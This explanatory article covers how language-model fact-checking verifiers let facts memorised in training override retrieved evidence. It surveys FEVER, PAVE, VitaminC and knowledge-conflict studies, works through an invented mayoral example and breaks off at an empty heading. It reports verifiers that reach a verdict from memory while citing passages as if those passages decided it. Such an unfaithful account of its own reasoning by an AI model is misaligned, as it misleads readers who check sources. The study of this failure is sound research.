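# Parametric knowledge overriding retrieved evidence in automated fact verification

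## How a fact-checking model gets a verdict from evidence and from memory

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether factual claims are true. A typical system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, compares the claim with them and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation that cites the passages. In most recent systems, a large language model makes the comparison. The model has also learned many facts in training, and those facts alone are often enough to settle a claim. When they point to a different verdict from the retrieved passages, the model may return the verdict from training and still write an explanation that attributes it to the passages.

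### From claim to verdict

A professional can spend hours or days checking a single claim, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). The survey divides automated fact-checking into claim detection, which picks out statements worth checking; evidence retrieval, which finds text for or against them; and claim verification, which produces a verdict and a written justification. Newsrooms work in much the same order, according to *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a study based on interviews with ten fact-checking professionals. Early automated systems produced only a verdict, and later ones added a few sentences of justification. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, generates the whole article.

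The standard dataset in the field is *FEVER*, short for Fact Extraction and VERification (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators turned sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages into short claims, then altered many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave each of the 185,445 claims one of three labels, which are the verdicts discussed below: supported, refuted, or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

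One example in the dataset is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Retrieval has to find two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's rank by population. The verdict step then has to combine the two sentences to reach "supported". Thorne and colleagues' first system ranked pages and sentences by the words they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and then used a small classifier to compare the best sentences with the claim. That classifier was too small to store many facts about Los Angeles, but a large language model can.

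In the current arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the system puts the retrieved passages, the claim and an instruction into the input of a language model, the verifier. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, write this as FC(c, S) → (l, E). The system takes a claim c and a set of sentences S, and returns a label l and a subset E of those sentences as its evidence. They instruct the verifier to check the claim "strictly against the provided evidence".

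### Why memory is present when the verifier decides

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the process they come to encode facts, such as who wrote a novel or where a riot happened. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; "memory" is a shorter term for it. Retrieved evidence is part of the model's input. Both affect the verdict because the model processes the evidence with the same parameters that encode the facts, and an ordinary verifier has no way to turn those facts off. An instruction to use only the evidence is also part of the input, so it may change how much weight the model gives the retrieved passages, but it doesn't remove the stored facts.

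A model's memory also ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the cutoff it publishes as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. That date is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other main current models. New models are already out of date when they are released. For example, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra with a release date of 3 September 2026 and an official cutoff of 30 April.

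Li and colleagues also measured how models' recall declines for more recent facts. They asked several models, without documents or web access, for the actual earnings per share of 50 large American companies in particular quarters. They counted an answer as right if it fell within five cents or ten per cent of the true figure, whichever was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 87.33% right for results announced before its knowledge began to thin out, and 31.33% for results announced after its knowledge had dropped to its lower level. An older model, used as a control for question difficulty, also did worse on the later results. Adjusting for this reduces Sol's drop from 56 points to about 47. Some guesses counted as right because the test required an answer every time and allowed a wide margin of error, but Sol still recalled less than half as much about the later period as about the earlier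 one.

A model's knowledge often does not stop cleanly at one date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a given source stops, judging by its behaviour. This is often very different from the date the developer reports. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help much either. xAI declared a cutoff of November 2024 for Grok-4, but Grok-4 gave November 2023.

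A model can rely on outdated facts without showing any sign of it. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It answered from outdated American standards and expressed no uncertainty, although that level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024.

### Override

A precise definition needs three verdicts on the same claim c:

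- V(c) is the closed-book verdict, which the verifier gives when it sees the claim and no evidence.
- V(c, e) is the verdict it gives when it sees the claim together with evidence e.
- R(c, e) is the verdict that the evidence alone warrants.

Override occurs when the verifier's verdict given the evidence, V(c, e), is the same as its closed-book verdict, V(c), but differs from the verdict the evidence calls for, R(c, e).

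An experimenter can get V(c) and V(c, e) by running the model twice, but R(c, e) requires a human judgement from someone who sets outside knowledge aside. Thorne and colleagues gave their annotators a similar rule, asking whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to believe it false. Their example was the claim that Shakira is Canadian. A sentence that calls her a Colombian singer looks like a refutation, but people can hold two citizenships, so the guidance was to choose "not enough information" and not to use world knowledge. Annotators will not always agree on such cases. Agreement on FEVER's labels was 0.68 (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which Thorne and colleagues found encouraging for so complex a task. Even with that level of agreement, some apparent overrides will be disputes about what the evidence warrants.

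By definition, override can occur only when memory and evidence disagree, meaning that V(c) and R(c, e) differ. The definition compares labels and doesn't identify what caused the verdict. A verifier that misreads an article may reach its closed-book verdict by accident. Two of the three labels are wrong answers, so a purely random misreading would match memory half the time. To show that memory was responsible, researchers have to change or remove the evidence and check whether the verdict changes.

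In an invented example, the town of Brackwater elects Ines Lind as mayor in May 2026 to replace Owen Pryce. The verifier's training data ends in February. In July a user submits the claim "Ines Lind is the mayor of Brackwater", and retrieval finds a June newspaper article reporting that Lind has taken office. The closed-book verdict V(c) is "refuted", because the model's memory has Pryce as mayor, but the article warrants "supported". If the verifier answers "supported", the evidence has corrected the closed-book verdict. If it answers "refuted", that is override, even though its explanation may still cite the article. "Not enough information" would also be a mistake, but not override, because it differs from the closed-book verdict.

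In that case, memory was wrong and the evidence was right. The table lists all four combinations of right and wrong. A source is "right" if it points to the true verdict.

| Memory | Evidence | If the verdict follows the evidence | If the verdict stays with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | True verdict | The same true verdict |
| Wrong | Right | True verdict; the evidence has corrected memory | Override, with a false verdict |
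| Right | Wrong | Over-following, with a false verdict | Override, with a true verdict |
| Wrong | Wrong | False verdict | False verdict; override only if the two sources err differently |

A verifier over-follows when it drops a correct closed-book verdict because of false evidence, which is the opposite of the error in the Brackwater story. Suppose the claim is that Pryce was mayor in 2025. The model's closed-book verdict is "supported", which is correct, but retrieval returns a hoax page that lists Lind as mayor that year. If the verifier switches to "refuted", it has over-followed. If it keeps "supported", its verdict is true, but it still meets the definition of override because the retrieved page warrants "refuted". The definition doesn't settle whether a verifier should keep its verdict in this case, which is a question for the design of remedies.

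Memory and evidence can also both be wrong. If retrieval had returned an undated profile of "Mayor Pryce" from before the election for the July claim about Lind, both sources would have been out of date and supported the verdict "refuted". Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, leave such cases out of their tests because neither source leads to a correct conclusion. They score the two kinds of conflict separately. The correction rate is the share of wrong closed-book verdicts that become right when the verifier sees accurate evidence, and the persistence rate is the share of right closed-book verdicts that stay right when it sees false evidence.

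### Why accuracy scores miss the problem

When V(c), V(c, e) and R(c, e) all agree, the output doesn't show whether the verdict came from the evidence or from memory. For example, a verifier that uses only the evidence and one that ignores it and repeats its closed-book verdict would both very likely answer "supported" on the claim about the Rodney King riots, since the facts are old and well documented. A test made up only of such claims would give both verifiers the same score.

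Accurate evidence can still contradict a model's memory when that memory is wrong, so Sun and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that standard benchmarks rule out conflict by pairing each claim with clean, accurate evidence. But such cases may be rare. On the claims in their main test, which came from existing fact-checking datasets, Qwen3-32B was right 87.72% of the time before it saw any evidence. If those claims were paired with accurate evidence, the model would still score 87.72% if it ignored the evidence. It would differ from a model that read the evidence carefully only on the remaining eighth of the claims, and an overall accuracy figure does not show results on those claims separately.

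Requiring a model to cite evidence does not show whether its verdict came from that evidence or from memory. FEVER's scoring has always counted a "supported" or "refuted" verdict as correct only if the system also returns the right sentences. With this requirement, the score of the best early system from Thorne and colleagues fell from 50.91% on labels alone to 31.87%. But the score only measures whether the sentences match the ones annotators chose, and a verifier can reach a verdict from memory and then pick out a sentence that fits. Measuring citation faithfulness, or whether a cited passage also helped cause the verdict, requires separate tests.

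Deng and colleagues tested whether an accurate verifier depended on the evidence it cited. With standard training on FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B got 96.18% of labels right, or 93.87% when it also had to cite at least one correct evidence sentence. They then deleted the sentences the model had cited and tested it again. A verifier that depended on those sentences should mostly have switched to "not enough information", but accuracy against the original labels fell by only about 11% of its starting value. Some of that stability may be legitimate, because other sentences on a page can support the same claim. Some of it probably comes from the training, which left out claims labelled "not enough information" and so gave the model no practice with that label. Even allowing for both explanations, the high accuracy score did not show how much the model relied on the evidence it cited.

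### A true verdict and a verdict that follows from the evidence

A verdict can be judged by whether it matches the world or by whether it follows from the evidence shown with it. These standards can conflict. In the Shakira example, "refuted" may well be true of the world but is still the wrong label for that sentence. With the Brackwater hoax page, the true verdict contradicts the only source shown. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for this reason. Many systems never assess whether their evidence is reliable, so they can report only how a claim relates to that evidence.

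The second standard matters to readers of a fact-check because they can test it themselves. The code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, commits members to "let the evidence dictate the conclusions" and to give sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work (IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*). All ten professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed talked about linking to their sources for that purpose. One, an American investigative journalist, said she would click through to every source an AI tool gave her to make sure it said what the tool claimed. In the Brackwater case, checking the source would reveal the override within a minute, since the June article reports that Lind is in office. But checking would not reveal that a model had reached its verdict from memory if the cited article happened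 to agree.

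## What a model concludes about a claim before it reads any evidence

To find out how many claims a model can settle without reading an article, researchers score its closed-book verdicts.

### How many claims memory can settle

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three datasets. HOVER's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, FEVEROUS draws on tables as well as text, and Climate-FEVER collects real claims about the climate. The models had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", first from the claim alone and then with the correct evidence in the prompt.

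| Dataset | Right with the claim alone | Right with the correct evidence | Gain for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% | 1–10 points |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% | 14–20 points |
| Climate-FEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% | 1–8 points |

Evidence can add little even when a model's memory is insufficient. On HOVER, the models still misjudged more than a third of the claims when given the right passages, so their main difficulty was probably combining the facts. The Climate-FEVER scores look more like the result of knowledge, but they should be compared with the score from giving the same answer every time. The published error rates imply that about 72% of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 72%, as Llama-3.1-8B did. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored about 11 points higher.

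Deng and colleagues found another sign that verifiers rely on memory when they check Climate-FEVER claims. They compared a verifier's internal state just before it answers from evidence with its state when the prompt tells it to use general knowledge. On this dataset the two states were close, even in a verifier they had trained to depend on evidence.

Closed-book accuracy depends on the claims as much as on the model. Qwen3-32B got 87.72% right in the test by Sun and colleagues, but 64% on HOVER and FEVEROUS. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a comparison of 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small models. Its main measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

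Asking the model whether the claim is true averaged 72.0. Adding the top five Google search snippets raised this to 77.5. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without search. Vazhentsev and colleagues also built INTRA, which trains a simple classifier on the activity in the network's middle layers and combines the layers' scores, ignoring the model's stated answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA reached 77.7, against 74.7 for the stated answer, so the network held some information about truth that was not reflected in its answers.

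Search helped Llama 3.1 8B on only two of the nine datasets, both made up of real claims that fact-checkers had examined. On AVeriTeC, which collects claims from the web, the score rose from 62.9 to 74.4. On X-Fact, which covers 25 languages, it rose from 51.9 to 73.3, though the score without search may be low partly because the models often refused to answer in languages other than English. On the other seven datasets, search made no difference or slightly lowered the score. One of these consists of sentences such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", and the model scored 98.6 on it without search.

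Models are less accurate from memory when they must choose among more verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to reproduce the six ratings used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance across the six ratings and has a maximum of 1. An earlier study that they cite got nearly 70% accuracy from GPT-3 on PolitiFact claims with just two labels. Part of that gap arises because a blind guess is right half the time with two equally common labels but only a sixth of the time with six. The rest suggests that a model may remember enough to judge whether a claim is closer to true or false, but not enough to give it a precise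 rating.

Newer models know more, but tests can overstate how much they know. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B write roughly 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the statements against Wikipedia and selected websites. They confirmed 68.4%, could not settle 30.5%, and found that the sources contradicted about 1%. By comparison, leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a standard exam-style test. Like MMLU, FEVER mostly covers topics that models have read about many times, because it was built from popular Wikipedia pages.

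### Knowledge or wording

A model can also get a closed-book verdict right without knowing anything about the subject, because the claim's phrasing can reveal the label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on FEVER claims without the evidence. It got 61.7% of the three-way labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The best system that read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher.

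To find the cause, they looked for two-word phrases that predicted a label. They ranked each phrase w for each label l by

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

which is high when a phrase is common and also strongly tied to the label. The top phrases for "refuted" were mostly negations. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" came with that label, as did 88% of those of "failed to". Adding a negation was an easy way for FEVER's annotators to make a true claim false.

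*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 79.09% on the two-label version of FEVER from the claim alone and 92.24% with evidence. On two collections of real fact-checked claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the model did better without the accompanying text than with it.

These classifiers learned which label "did not" predicts by training on labels from the same dataset they were tested on. A large language model that is only prompted has not seen such labels unless its training text included the dataset. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible for all three of their datasets, which are older than the models. A verifier fine-tuned on FEVER, like the one Deng and colleagues tested, was trained on that dataset's labels, as these classifiers were.

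Several tests can help separate the effect of a claim's wording from that of the model's stored knowledge. Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, with different word representations. It scored 57.3% with representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some world knowledge, and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success came from phrasing. That result doesn't transfer to modern models, which store far more knowledge.

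For such a model, a test that keeps the wording fixed and changes only the facts is more informative. The dataset of cities gives each city one true and one false sentence in the same form. Phrasing cannot distinguish them, so a score of 98.6 has to come from something the model learned about the cities or from having seen the test sentences themselves. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that such prior exposure inflates results on datasets of this kind. A researcher could also replace the names in a claim with invented ones. This would keep the wording but prevent the model from using what it remembers about the original names, so any remaining accuracy would be due to the wording.

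Schuster and colleagues also wrote a symmetric test set, in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" also appears with a false biography that calls him American. A model that looks only at the claim gets exactly half of these pairs right. The accuracy of BERT trained with evidence fell from 86.2% on the ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the newly written ones. The test detects reliance on the claim, but it can't distinguish a model that remembered Roth's nationality and ignored the biography from one that went by the claim's phrasing.

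Memory and phrasing can favor opposite verdicts. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model whose training data predates her win would still lean towards "supported", while the phrase "failed to" would push a FEVER-trained classifier towards "refuted", which is now correct. The closed-book verdict V(c) therefore includes whatever the model infers from phrasing, and a verifier that keeps this verdict despite contrary evidence isn't necessarily relying on a remembered fact.

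### Confident and uncertain starting points

A single closed-book verdict doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Sun and colleagues measured this in PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), the test that produced the correction and persistence rates. They took claims from PolitiFact, the rumour-checking site Snopes and QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims, and asked the model ten separate times to answer "support" or "refute" for each claim without evidence. They counted the model as confident if all ten answers agreed and as uncertain otherwise. Comparing the answers with the true label gives four prior states, shown here as rounded shares of each model's results.

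| Model | Confident and right | Uncertain but right | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 3% | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 2% | 34% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 3% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10% | 19% | 21% |
| Llama3-8B | 46% | 15% | 27% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 20% | 19% | 38% |

Agreement across ten runs is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. About 35% of the confident verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were wrong. These errors matter most for override, because accurate evidence corrected confident errors less often than uncertain ones in most of the models. A seventh model, Mistral-7B, was right only 14.74% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so that figure can't simply measure what the model knows.

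The method also makes models look more certain than they are. Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the more likely answer come up even more often than its probability. If a model gives "refute" a probability of 70%, at that temperature it will answer "refute" about 94% of the time, and all ten runs will agree more often than not. With Llama3-8B, the share of uncertain claims kept growing as runs were added, up to about 20. The division still reflects a real difference, since in a separate check on GPT-4o-mini, consistent verdicts had probabilities close to 1, while those of inconsistent verdicts varied widely.

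Refutations made up 86% of Mistral-7B's confident, correct verdicts and more than 59% of every other model's. Sun and colleagues infer that models are better at recognising false claims than at confirming true ones. That inference depends on the share of false claims in the test set, which they do not give. The share may be high, because fact-checking sites tend to examine claims that look dubious. If 60% of the claims were false, refutations would make up about 60% of the confident, correct verdicts from a model equally good at both tasks.

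In the FEVEROUS results from Bernardelle and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B caught 91% of the false claims but accepted only 34% of the true ones. A model that labels a claim "refuted" whenever it doesn't recognise it would produce this pattern, but so would a model with a general lean towards "refuted".

Tests that allow only two labels hide this kind of ignorance. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) also let Llama 3.1 8B answer "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Working from memory on 500 AVeriTeC claims, the model chose "not enough evidence" for 235. Some closed-book verdicts in two-label tests are probably guesses that the model would not have made if it could have abstained.

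### Memory in the search for evidence

A language model's memory can affect a fact-check before the verifier sees any documents. Some systems ask a model to write an imaginary passage about the claim, then search for real documents that resemble it. The passage may contain errors, but it usually shares more vocabulary with a useful source than the claim does. In the Brackwater example, a model whose memory ends in February could write about Mayor Owen Pryce, and the search might rank old articles about Pryce above the June report on Ines Lind.

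Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, examined how much of these passages is invented. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims led to a passage with at least one sentence that followed from the correct evidence, depending on the model, dataset and method. The highest figure, for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, may be somewhat inflated, because the filter removed only near-copies of the claim and a reworded true claim would also follow from the evidence.

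Passages written by GPT-4o-mini helped retrieval mainly where the model had already learned the facts. On FEVER, a keyword search with the claim alone found 31% of the correct evidence in its top five results. With the passages added, the search found 40.5% for claims where the passage matched the evidence and 23.8% for the rest. The 31% covers all claims, so the unmatched ones may have been harder to search for in the first place. Still, a technique that works best on facts the model has learned will be least useful for obscure or recent claims.

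Bakke and Heggelund tested the effect of deliberately slanting the passages. They used a smaller version of HerO, which came second in a 2024 fact-checking competition, with Llama 3.1 8B at every step. For each of the 500 claims, the model wrote supporting, refuting and balanced passages, and the system ran a separate search with each set.

The model refused at least once for 94 claims when asked for supporting passages, but for only two when asked for refuting passages, so the search loses mostly supporting material. Bakke and Heggelund describe the refusals as concerning claims that the model "believes to be false", but they also point to safety training. One of the refused claims was that 5G causes COVID-19, and a model trained to avoid health misinformation might refuse that request regardless of its parametric knowledge. Comparing the refusals with the closed-book verdicts on the same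 claims would help separate the two explanations.

The slant of the search changed which documents the system found. Bakke and Heggelund measured overlap as the number of documents two searches shared, divided by the number that either had found. It was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones, so in each comparison about half of the pooled documents came from only one search. An overlap of 0.42 still means that two lists of equal length have about 59% of their documents in common.

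The overall share of each verdict barely changed. Compared with the normal system, the supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The other two sets changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verifier may have relied on a few key documents, or that the different documents said much the same thing.

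Stable totals can hide changes in individual verdicts, since a claim that moves from "supported" to "refuted" cancels one that moves the other way. One false claim, linking a politician to hospice fraud, was labelled "conflicting evidence" with supporting passages, "refuted" with refuting or balanced ones, and "not enough evidence" in the normal system. Bakke and Heggelund chose this claim because its verdicts differed, so it shows that such changes occur but not how often.

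Override would also produce stable verdicts, because a verifier that repeats its closed-book verdict gives the same answer whatever the search returns. The closed-book results make override unlikely to be the whole explanation. The full system agreed with the model's unaided verdict on only 31.2% of claims, and it gave a definite answer on nearly all the claims that the model alone had labelled "not enough evidence". Agreement was much higher, at 81.2%, on the 133 claims that the model had refuted from memory. But the full system refuted two thirds of all claims, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The rest could have arisen either because memory decided the verdict or because the evidence also refuted the claim.

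## What happens when the evidence is replaced by contradictory evidence

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on its memory or on the retrieved documents by changing the documents to contradict its memory, then checking which one the new verdict matches.

### The substitution experiment

In the Brackwater example, Owen Pryce really was mayor in 2025, and the verifier's closed-book verdict on that claim is "supported". A substitution experiment on the claim has four steps:

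1. Ask the verifier about the claim alone and record its closed-book verdict, V(c).
2. Show it the claim with a genuine passage, such as a 2025 council report naming Pryce as mayor, and check that it still answers "supported".
3. Turn the passage into counterfactual evidence by altering it until it warrants "refuted", for instance by replacing Pryce's name with Ines Lind's.
4. Show the verifier the claim with the altered passage and compare the new verdict with V(c).

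If the verdict switches from "supported" to "refuted", the altered text must be the cause, because nothing else in the input has changed. Running the model several times guards against random variation. A verdict that stays "supported" counts as override but is harder to interpret, because the verifier could have missed the alteration.

When a model's closed-book verdict is wrong, an accurate passage contradicts it, so the experimenter doesn't need to forge evidence. This test is closer to the ordinary work of a fact-checking system, which retrieves documents partly to correct its model's errors and supply facts the model never learned.

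Researchers have obtained contradictory passages by swapping names, having a language model write new text, or collecting real revisions of documents. The results depend heavily on which method they use.

### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the name swap for question answering, where the model returns a short answer instead of a verdict. One of their passages reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked the model whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

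They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the genuine passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original name, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. A model that always followed the altered passage would score 0.

The main model, Google's T5, repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, which asks about news articles. Much of this came from memorizing the training questions. For the Natural Questions model, M_R was 29.5% on questions it had trained on and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in training. Adding swapped passages to the training data reduced M_R on the trained questions to 2.6%.

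The ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither name. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. Swapping the name can therefore disrupt how a model reads the passage without making it give the original answer.

Some of the altered passages were also of poor quality. Human graders found 84% of the substituted answers grammatical, compared with 98% of the original answers. They identified the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

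### Passages written to order

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that crudely swapping the answer in a passage made models look less receptive to evidence than they are. Their example replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA. The sentence still mentions the USA and the Washington Monument, both strongly associated with the original answer. A model that sticks with "Washington D.C." is relying on associations learned in training, but the passage meant to contradict that answer also reminds the model of it.

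To avoid this, they asked each model a question without evidence and had it explain its answer. They chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. A separate model checked that the passage supported the new answer. They also showed each model its own explanation as evidence and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, so most of the remaining answers were stable.

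Models that had often kept their original answers after a name swap usually changed them when given these passages. When two passages contradicted a model's memory and none supported it, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works. GPT-4's was 8.9%, and none of the eight models exceeded 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions are closer to fact-checking, the ratios ranged from 2.6% to 44.9%.

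Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, but their passages differ from name swaps in other ways. One passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites an official government website, describes a royal palace in the town and restates the conclusion. Swapping a name adds none of this, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coherence from that of repetition or an appeal to authority.

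The low ratios also depend on all the evidence contradicting the model's memory. When the models were given one passage that supported their memory and one that contradicted it, the ratio on PopQA rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. A search for a disputed claim will often return both kinds of passage.

### Real document revisions

Wikipedia's editing history contains contradictory passages that were not written to test models. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used it to build a fact-checking dataset called VitaminC. They collected about 200 million revisions, used a classifier to select about 305,000 edited sentences, and had annotators identify the 107,056 edits that changed a fact. For each of these edits, where possible, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one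 refutes, and another for which the reverse is true.

One edit changed the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The first version supports the claim that sales were below 5 million, and the second refutes it. The two passages have the same style and almost the same words. A verifier that ignored them would give the same verdict both times.

When a claim's evidence was replaced by contradictory evidence, a classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time. With VitaminC added to its training, it did so 86% of the time. VitaminC also includes artificial edits to FEVER's evidence, made in the same way as the earlier symmetric test set, so that its claims cover more than the numbers and other details that Wikipedia editors often update.

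Like the symmetric set, VitaminC can't be used to separate reliance on memory from reliance on the claim's phrasing. A classifier may also give the same verdict for both pieces of evidence because it fails to identify 5.264 million as more than 5 million, so the improvement after training could come partly from reading the evidence more closely.

### PAVE: right and wrong verdicts under pressure

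PAVE, a test by Sun and colleagues, applies the experiment to both correct and incorrect closed-book verdicts. Each of its 10,866 claims is labeled true or false and comes with a genuine passage.

GPT-4o produced the false evidence in two forms. For the entity version, it listed the names, dates and other details in the genuine passage that affected the verdict, then replaced each with another of the same type. In one passage, American strikes in Yemen in March 2025 became strikes in Oman in March 2026. For the semantic version, GPT-4o wrote a new passage. The prompt gave it the claim and its label, but not the genuine passage, and asked for "convincing fake content" in favour of the opposite label.

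Let W be the set of claims that the verifier judges wrongly from memory and K the set it judges correctly. For each claim c, let y be the true label, e⁺ the accurate evidence and e⁻ the false evidence. The correction rate (CR) and persistence rate (PR) are

CR = (number of claims in W for which V(c, e⁺) = y) / (number of claims in W)

PR = (number of claims in K for which V(c, e⁻) = y) / (number of claims in K).

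The margin combines them:

Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1.

The term 1 − PR is the share of correct verdicts that false evidence overturns. A positive margin therefore means accurate evidence corrects the verifier more often than false evidence misleads it.

The next table gives the results for confident and uncertain closed-book verdicts. A verdict is "confident" if all ten runs without evidence agreed. The last column applies the margin formula to all of a model's claims together, using the published totals.

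| Model | Confident errors corrected | Uncertain errors corrected | Confident right verdicts kept | Uncertain right verdicts kept | Published margin | Margin over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 67.0% | 71.7% | 44.1% | +0.235 | +0.137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 60.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Phi-4 | 42.8% | 58.6% | 49.4% | 48.8% | −0.004 | +0.024 |
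| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 47.4% | 50.6% | 60.8% | −0.115 | −0.172 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.4% | 27.3% | 71.6% | 55.8% | −0.190 | −0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.7% | 57.6% | 40.2% | 25.3% | −0.521 | −0.331 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.8% | 40.2% | 30.0% | 33.0% | −0.661 | −0.356 |

The two margins differ because the published one is a sum. Sun and colleagues calculate a margin for confident verdicts and another for uncertain ones, then add them. A caption in the paper mentions this, but the printed formula does not. For DeepSeek-V3 the calculation is

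confident: 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.1245

uncertain: 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.1104

total: 0.1245 + 0.1104 = 0.2349, or +0.235 after rounding.

The published scale therefore runs from −2 to +2. It also gives confident and uncertain verdicts equal weight, although only about 7% of DeepSeek-V3's closed-book verdicts were uncertain. Calculating the score over all claims keeps DeepSeek-V3 in first place but changes the sign of Phi-4's score and puts Mistral-7B ahead of Qwen3-32B. The broad division between better and worse models remains, but small differences in the ranking mean little.

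Sun and colleagues also argue from these results that high closed-book accuracy doesn't make a verifier reliable. Qwen3-32B judged 87.72% of all claims correctly from memory, but only 44.70% of all claims were judged correctly from memory and stayed correct after the model saw false evidence. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 64.17% and 45.06%. These results support the general point, but DeepSeek-V3 overtakes Qwen3-32B by only 0.36 points, and Qwen3-32B's results varied widely between runs.

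The low correction rates for confident errors, which range from 24.7% to 43.7%, are the clearest sign of override. A verifier that chose between the two labels at random would correct half of its errors, so careless reading alone cannot explain these results. Something biased the verdicts towards the closed-book answer, whether it was a remembered fact, the claim's wording or a general tendency to choose one label.

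### Easily misled but rarely corrected

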